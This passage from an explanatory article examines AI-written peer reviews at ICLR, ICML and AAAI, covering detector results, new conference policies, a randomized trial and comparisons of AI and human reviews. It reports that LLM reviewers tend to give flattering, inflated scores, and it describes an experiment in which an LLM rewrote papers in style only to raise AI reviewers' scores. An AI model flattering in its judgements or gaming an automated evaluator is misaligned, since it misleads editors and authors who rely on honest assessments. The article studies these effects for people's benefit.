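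The 22 papers in the third row are the most troubling. If Pangram was wrong about one of them, its authors told the truth when they said they had not used AI, and the chairs counted that statement against them. The result for the 159 older papers suggests that such errors would be rare for text that people wrote unaided, but it is less reassuring for authors who had an LLM fix their English and didn't think that was worth declaring.

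### ICLR's new rules

For ICLR's 2027 round, its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows reviewers limited help from AI. It requires anyone who uses an LLM to generate or edit any part of a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment and everything they typed into the LLM. Senior area chairs and program chairs can see this material, but authors cannot. ICLR suggests that reviewers consider submitting their original assessment instead of using an LLM.

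Reviewers misrepresent their work if they have an LLM write the "original" assessment, or if their final review differs substantially from it. ICLR may use detectors as well as these records to find problems. Penalties include desk rejection of all the reviewer's papers and restrictions on future submissions.

An organiser who can compare the review with the notes can judge whether a person's assessment lies behind the text, which Pangram's label can't show. But a reviewer who hides their use of an LLM leaves the box empty, and the organisers must again rely on detectors and complaints. An LLM can also produce convincingly rough notes.

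Authors must now include a section on their use of AI. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires them to disclose AI help with hypotheses, methods, proofs and the interpretation of results, but only recommends disclosing that an LLM drafted parts of the paper.

ICLR also limited each author to 20 submitted papers, at most one of which may lack an author qualified to review. Its reasons included the shortage of expert reviewers and the ease of producing "paper-shaped objects" with AI. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had come from teams that supplied no reviewer.

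The shortage has probably got worse. According to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from the theoretical computer science conference STOC, ICLR 2027 received 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before. At four reviews each, they would need 240,000 reviews, minus those for papers the organisers rejected early. ICLR requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers, unless they already serve as an area chair or another kind of organiser. This quota gives people a reason to have an LLM write their reviews.

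ICLR scheduled the release of its 2027 reviews for 5 November 2026 and final decisions for 16 December. It had promised a separate post on reviewers who delegate their work to AI, but by early December it appears to have published no figures on AI-generated reviews in the new round. Authors can run the reviews they receive through Pangram and post the scores, but these posts are complaints about individual cases, and people with a bad review are the most likely to make them.

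## What AI-written reviews do to peer review

In Pangram's data, reviews with more AI text were longer and gave papers higher scores, while papers with more AI text received lower scores. Emi published these correlations along with the 21% figure and argued that many reviewers were using LLMs to judge the papers as well as to write the reviews.

### Higher scores

Emi reasons that if LLMs only reworded reviewers' opinions, the scores wouldn't change, so AI-generated and human reviews should have the same average score. The averages differed, and LLMs tend to flatter, so Emi concludes that the LLMs generated the opinions as well as the wording.

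The higher scores in AI-written reviews don't show that using an LLM raises scores, because reviewers chose whether to use one. Inexperienced reviewers might both mark generously and rely on an LLM. Someone who likes a paper but has little to say about it might have an LLM fill out the review. Reviewers also bid for papers, so those who used LLMs may have ended up with better ones. Comparing reviews of the same paper would account for differences between papers, but not between reviewers.

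Emi is probably right that LLMs are generous, though. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four models accepted nearly all of the papers and the other two accepted about two thirds, while the conference itself accepted fewer than 25% of submissions. Baumann and colleagues had LLMs review 60 ICLR 2026 papers and told them to accept only the best. GPT models gave an average score of 7.3 out of 10, Claude gave 6.1, and human reviewers gave 4.3. Reviewers who copied an LLM's score would therefore have produced the pattern Pangram found, but so would lenient reviewers who used an LLM only for the writing.

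Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had already described this pattern in *The AI Review Lottery* (2025), a study of an earlier ICLR round. They reported that AI-assisted reviews boosted papers' scores and acceptance rates. Reviewers in that round had also chosen for themselves whether to use an LLM.

Emi regards the extra length of AI-generated reviews as padding that wastes authors' time, especially since many authors have already asked an LLM for comments before submitting. Emi also suggests that authors often use LLMs to take shortcuts in their papers. Both explanations are plausible, but the correlations alone can't confirm them.

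### Reviews that resemble each other

Conferences give each paper several reviewers partly so they will notice different things. Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI-generated reviews are more alike by turning all 75,800 ICLR reviews into vectors and comparing reviews of different papers. The average cosine similarity was 0.486 among reviews Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated and 0.467 among all the others. The difference was small, about 0.3 standard deviations, but it appeared in all 21 of ICLR's subject areas.

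Some difference was almost inevitable, because EditLens selects reviews for LLM-like wording, which the vectors also capture, so the selected reviews should resemble each other at least a little. The difference grew slightly when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions, which suggests that it doesn't come just from stock phrases in the summaries. But LLMs also use stock questions. In the simulated reviews, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in ICLR's reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

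In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) compared the criticisms themselves. An LLM listed the problems each review raised, then grouped those that described the same fault in the same paper. Gusev defined the overlap between two reviews as the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises five problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

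The average overlap between reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. In 2026, a third review raised an average of 6.12 problems not found in the other two, compared with 5.46 in 2027. Reviewers still gave authors mostly different criticisms, but fewer of them.

LLM use seems to explain only part of the rise in overlap. Gusev ran the MELD detector on the reviews and found that overlap had also risen between reviews it did not flag, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If every pair of reviews had changed by that much, overall overlap would have risen by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, but Gusev calls this an accounting exercise, not a measured effect of LLM use.

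Across the 2026 and 2027 rounds, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Wording explains little of this difference, because overlap rose by less than one point when an LLM rewrote old human reviews while keeping their substance.

MELD's flags cover much more than Pangram's top label because MELD also flags about 40% of human-written reviews that an LLM has polished. It flagged 44.6% of ICLR's reviews in 2026 and 62.7% in 2027, while a second detector, GigaCheck, flagged about 17% in both years. So it isn't clear how much LLM use grew between the two rounds.

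ICLR also changed its review form for 2027, asking for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which may have steered reviewers towards the same main flaws. More overlap isn't always bad. If the many new submissions included more papers with glaring faults, careful reviewers would agree more often even without using an LLM.

### Whose scores predict acceptance

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI scores predicted ICLR's decisions on the 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. They used AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score 0.710.

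The human average probably had an unfair advantage, because it usually covered more reviews. If a fifth of reviews were AI-generated and these were spread at random over papers with four reviews each, papers with at least one AI-generated review had an average of 1.4 AI-generated reviews and 2.6 others. (The imbalance is smaller if "human" excludes AI-edited reviews.) Averaging several scores cancels some of the reviewers' individual errors. If those errors were independent and normally distributed, averaging three scores that each had an AUC of 0.710 would give about 0.83. The number of reviews could therefore explain the whole gap, although this is a best case for averaging. Comparing one human score with one AI score per paper would be fairer.

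Area chairs may also have widened the gap. Those who discounted the reviews that ICLR's own detectors had flagged would have followed the human scores more closely, whether or not those scores were better.

### The randomized trial at ICML

Differences between the people who use LLMs and the people who don't weaken most of these comparisons. Dudík and ten co-authors got round this at ICML 2026 by randomizing whether Policy A (no LLMs) or Policy B (limited use) applied. The team ran two experiments:

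- **Papers:** The authors of 16,877 papers had agreed to Policy B. The team switched a random 10% of these papers to Policy A, so that only reviewers under the ban could review them. The rest could have reviewers from either group.
- **Reviewers:** Among reviewers who were happy with either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed Policy B, the team randomly put 1,008 under Policy A and 912 under Policy B. They then compared the two groups' reviews of the same papers, using 940 papers that had at least one review from each.

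The first experiment gave these results:

| | Switched to Policy A | Kept under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Across the two experiments, reviews were 5.5–7% longer where ICML allowed limited LLM use. Only this difference in length is larger than chance would easily produce. Scores in the second experiment also barely differed, by 0.002 points.

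Area chairs rated the reviews of Policy B papers slightly higher in the first experiment, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but the second experiment found no difference. Adjusting for review length halved the difference in the first experiment. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS had shown that people give higher ratings to reviews padded without adding information, so the area chairs may simply have liked longer reviews.

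The trial can't show that AI-written reviews are harmless, because it compared two sets of rules rather than human reviews with AI ones. Both policies banned AI-written reviews, and reviewers broke both. The rules did change behaviour. Pangram classed 58.8% of a sample of reviews of the switched papers as human-written, against 37.0% for the papers that stayed under Policy B, so the share with some LLM involvement was about 22 percentage points higher under Policy B. If that involvement had raised a review's score by 0.2 points, the average score under Policy B would have been only about 0.04 points higher, which the trial couldn't have told apart from chance. The results suggest that limited LLM use is unlikely to have a large effect on scores, but they can't show what happens when an LLM writes the whole review.

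### How many reviewers broke the ban

ICML's organisers and Dudík's team had three ways of measuring LLM use under Policy A, and the results are far apart:

| Measure | Result under Policy A |
|---|---|
| Phrases planted in the PDFs | About 1.5% of 53,000 reviews contained them |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers (165 of 732) said they had used an LLM |
| Pangram | 47.8% of sampled reviews were AI-generated or mixed |

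The planted phrases are easy to evade. The survey should detect more rule-breaking, but people may hide it even when they are anonymous, and ICML didn't survey the reviewers it had already caught. Reviewers who had won ICML's top reviewing award were also overrepresented, though reweighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the result.

Pangram classed the remaining 52.2% of the sampled reviews as human-written. The sample had only a few hundred reviews, so the true share could plausibly be from 46% to 58%. Pangram rarely flags purely human text and misses a lot of polishing, so the survey figure is probably too low. However, the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the survey counts people and Pangram counts reviews.

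Among the Policy B reviewers who answered the survey, 36.5% admitted to at least one use that the policy banned. About 16% said an LLM had drafted an outline or part of a review, and about 23% said it had expanded their notes into full text, a use the policy didn't mention. This supports the suspicion that many of the reviews Pangram labels fully AI-generated started as a person's notes. But Emi's charge may still apply to some reviewers, since nearly 15% had asked an LLM for a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and one respondent admitted that an LLM had sometimes influenced them to change their final judgement.

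Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload, or said they weren't sure where the line was.

### AI reviews that carry a label

When a reviewer secretly submits an LLM's review, it replaces a human expert's. The area chair doesn't know which model wrote it, what instructions the model had, or whether another reviewer of the same paper used the same model. A conference can avoid these problems by openly adding an AI review to the human ones.

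AAAI, another large AI conference, did so for its 2026 round. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of 22,977 papers received one labelled AI review, without a score, in addition to at least two human reviews. An LLM checked each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

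To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had an LLM plant 783 errors in published papers. The system caught 64% of them, while the same model with a single prompt caught 43%. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot and asks for a review will probably get results closer to those of the single prompt.

AAAI also surveyed authors, reviewers and area chairs and received 5,834 responses, each about one review. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantages were in finding technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2) and raising points that people hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents also found AI reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Nearly half of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had missed something a person would probably have caught.

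The respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews were AI-generated. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did, perhaps partly because an AI review without a score couldn't count towards a rejection the way a human review could.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make a stronger case. They took 124 manuscripts and 134 expert reviews of them from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same manuscripts. GPT-5.5, a different company's model, then compared the reviews in pairs. In the overall comparison, made without the manuscripts, it chose the AI review every time, according to Turner (2026) in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*. When King and Worthington repeated this comparison with the manuscripts included, the AI review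 still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

An LLM might favour another LLM's writing, so King and Worthington also asked three former journal editors to judge ten of the pairs without telling them that an AI had written one of the reviews. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews contained no invented sources and about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews.

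Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that an LLM came up with the criteria for the comparison and that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. Ten pairs is also a small sample, even with three judges. But the AI reviews won by so much, against experts paid to be thorough, that these objections probably don't overturn the result. A tired volunteer with four papers to review would be unlikely to do better than those experts.

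The result is limited to the Harvard service, which helps authors improve drafts and doesn't decide which papers to publish. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if all journals switched to AI reviews. Even if an LLM wrote the best single review of every paper, Gusev's results suggest that its review would add less when another reviewer had also used an LLM.

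### Crowding out, checking and gaming

Alex Imas, one of the two Chicago economists who compared detectors, has made two arguments against accepting AI-generated reviews from reviewers. Emi's post summarises both.

The first is that AI reviews take so little effort to produce that they would displace human judgement within a few rounds. Imas calls this a pooling equilibrium, the economist's term for when people who behave differently can't be told apart. If an area chair can't distinguish a careful human review from an LLM's, careful reviewers get no more credit than anyone else and have less reason to make the effort. Labels remove much of this problem, provided that the human reviewers don't secretly use LLMs.

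Imas's second argument is that checking whether an AI review is good takes as much work as reviewing the paper, and that if LLMs do write better reviews than people, the conference might as well automate the whole process. The claim about checking is largely right for a single review. An area chair can look up a suspicious reference in a minute, but has to read the paper to find out what the review missed. Organisers who run their own system can instead test it on many papers beforehand, as AAAI's team did with planted errors, but they can't do that for whatever model and prompt a reviewer used in secret.

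An official system would also have a weakness, because authors could tailor their papers to it. Baumann and colleagues gave an LLM the source text of 60 ICLR papers and an AI review of each, and told it to rewrite each paper for a higher score. The LLM could not run new experiments, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Across four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10.

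They attribute the increase mainly to style, such as more hedging and more words like "robust". Some of it could reflect clearer writing, though, since the LLM was also responding to specific criticisms. They didn't show the rewritten papers to human reviewers, so it's unknown whether people would have raised their scores too. (Emi's finding that papers with more AI text scored lower doesn't settle this, because it compares different papers and not two versions of the same one.)

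King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official review prompt and have authors submit the resulting AI review with their paper. Authors could revise against the prompt as often as they liked, which would help them fix real faults but also make the review easy to game. They therefore propose that the editor also read a second AI review, made with a prompt the journal keeps private. A private prompt might not be enough, because Baumann and colleagues' rewrites raised scores from reviewing models other than the one that did the rewriting.
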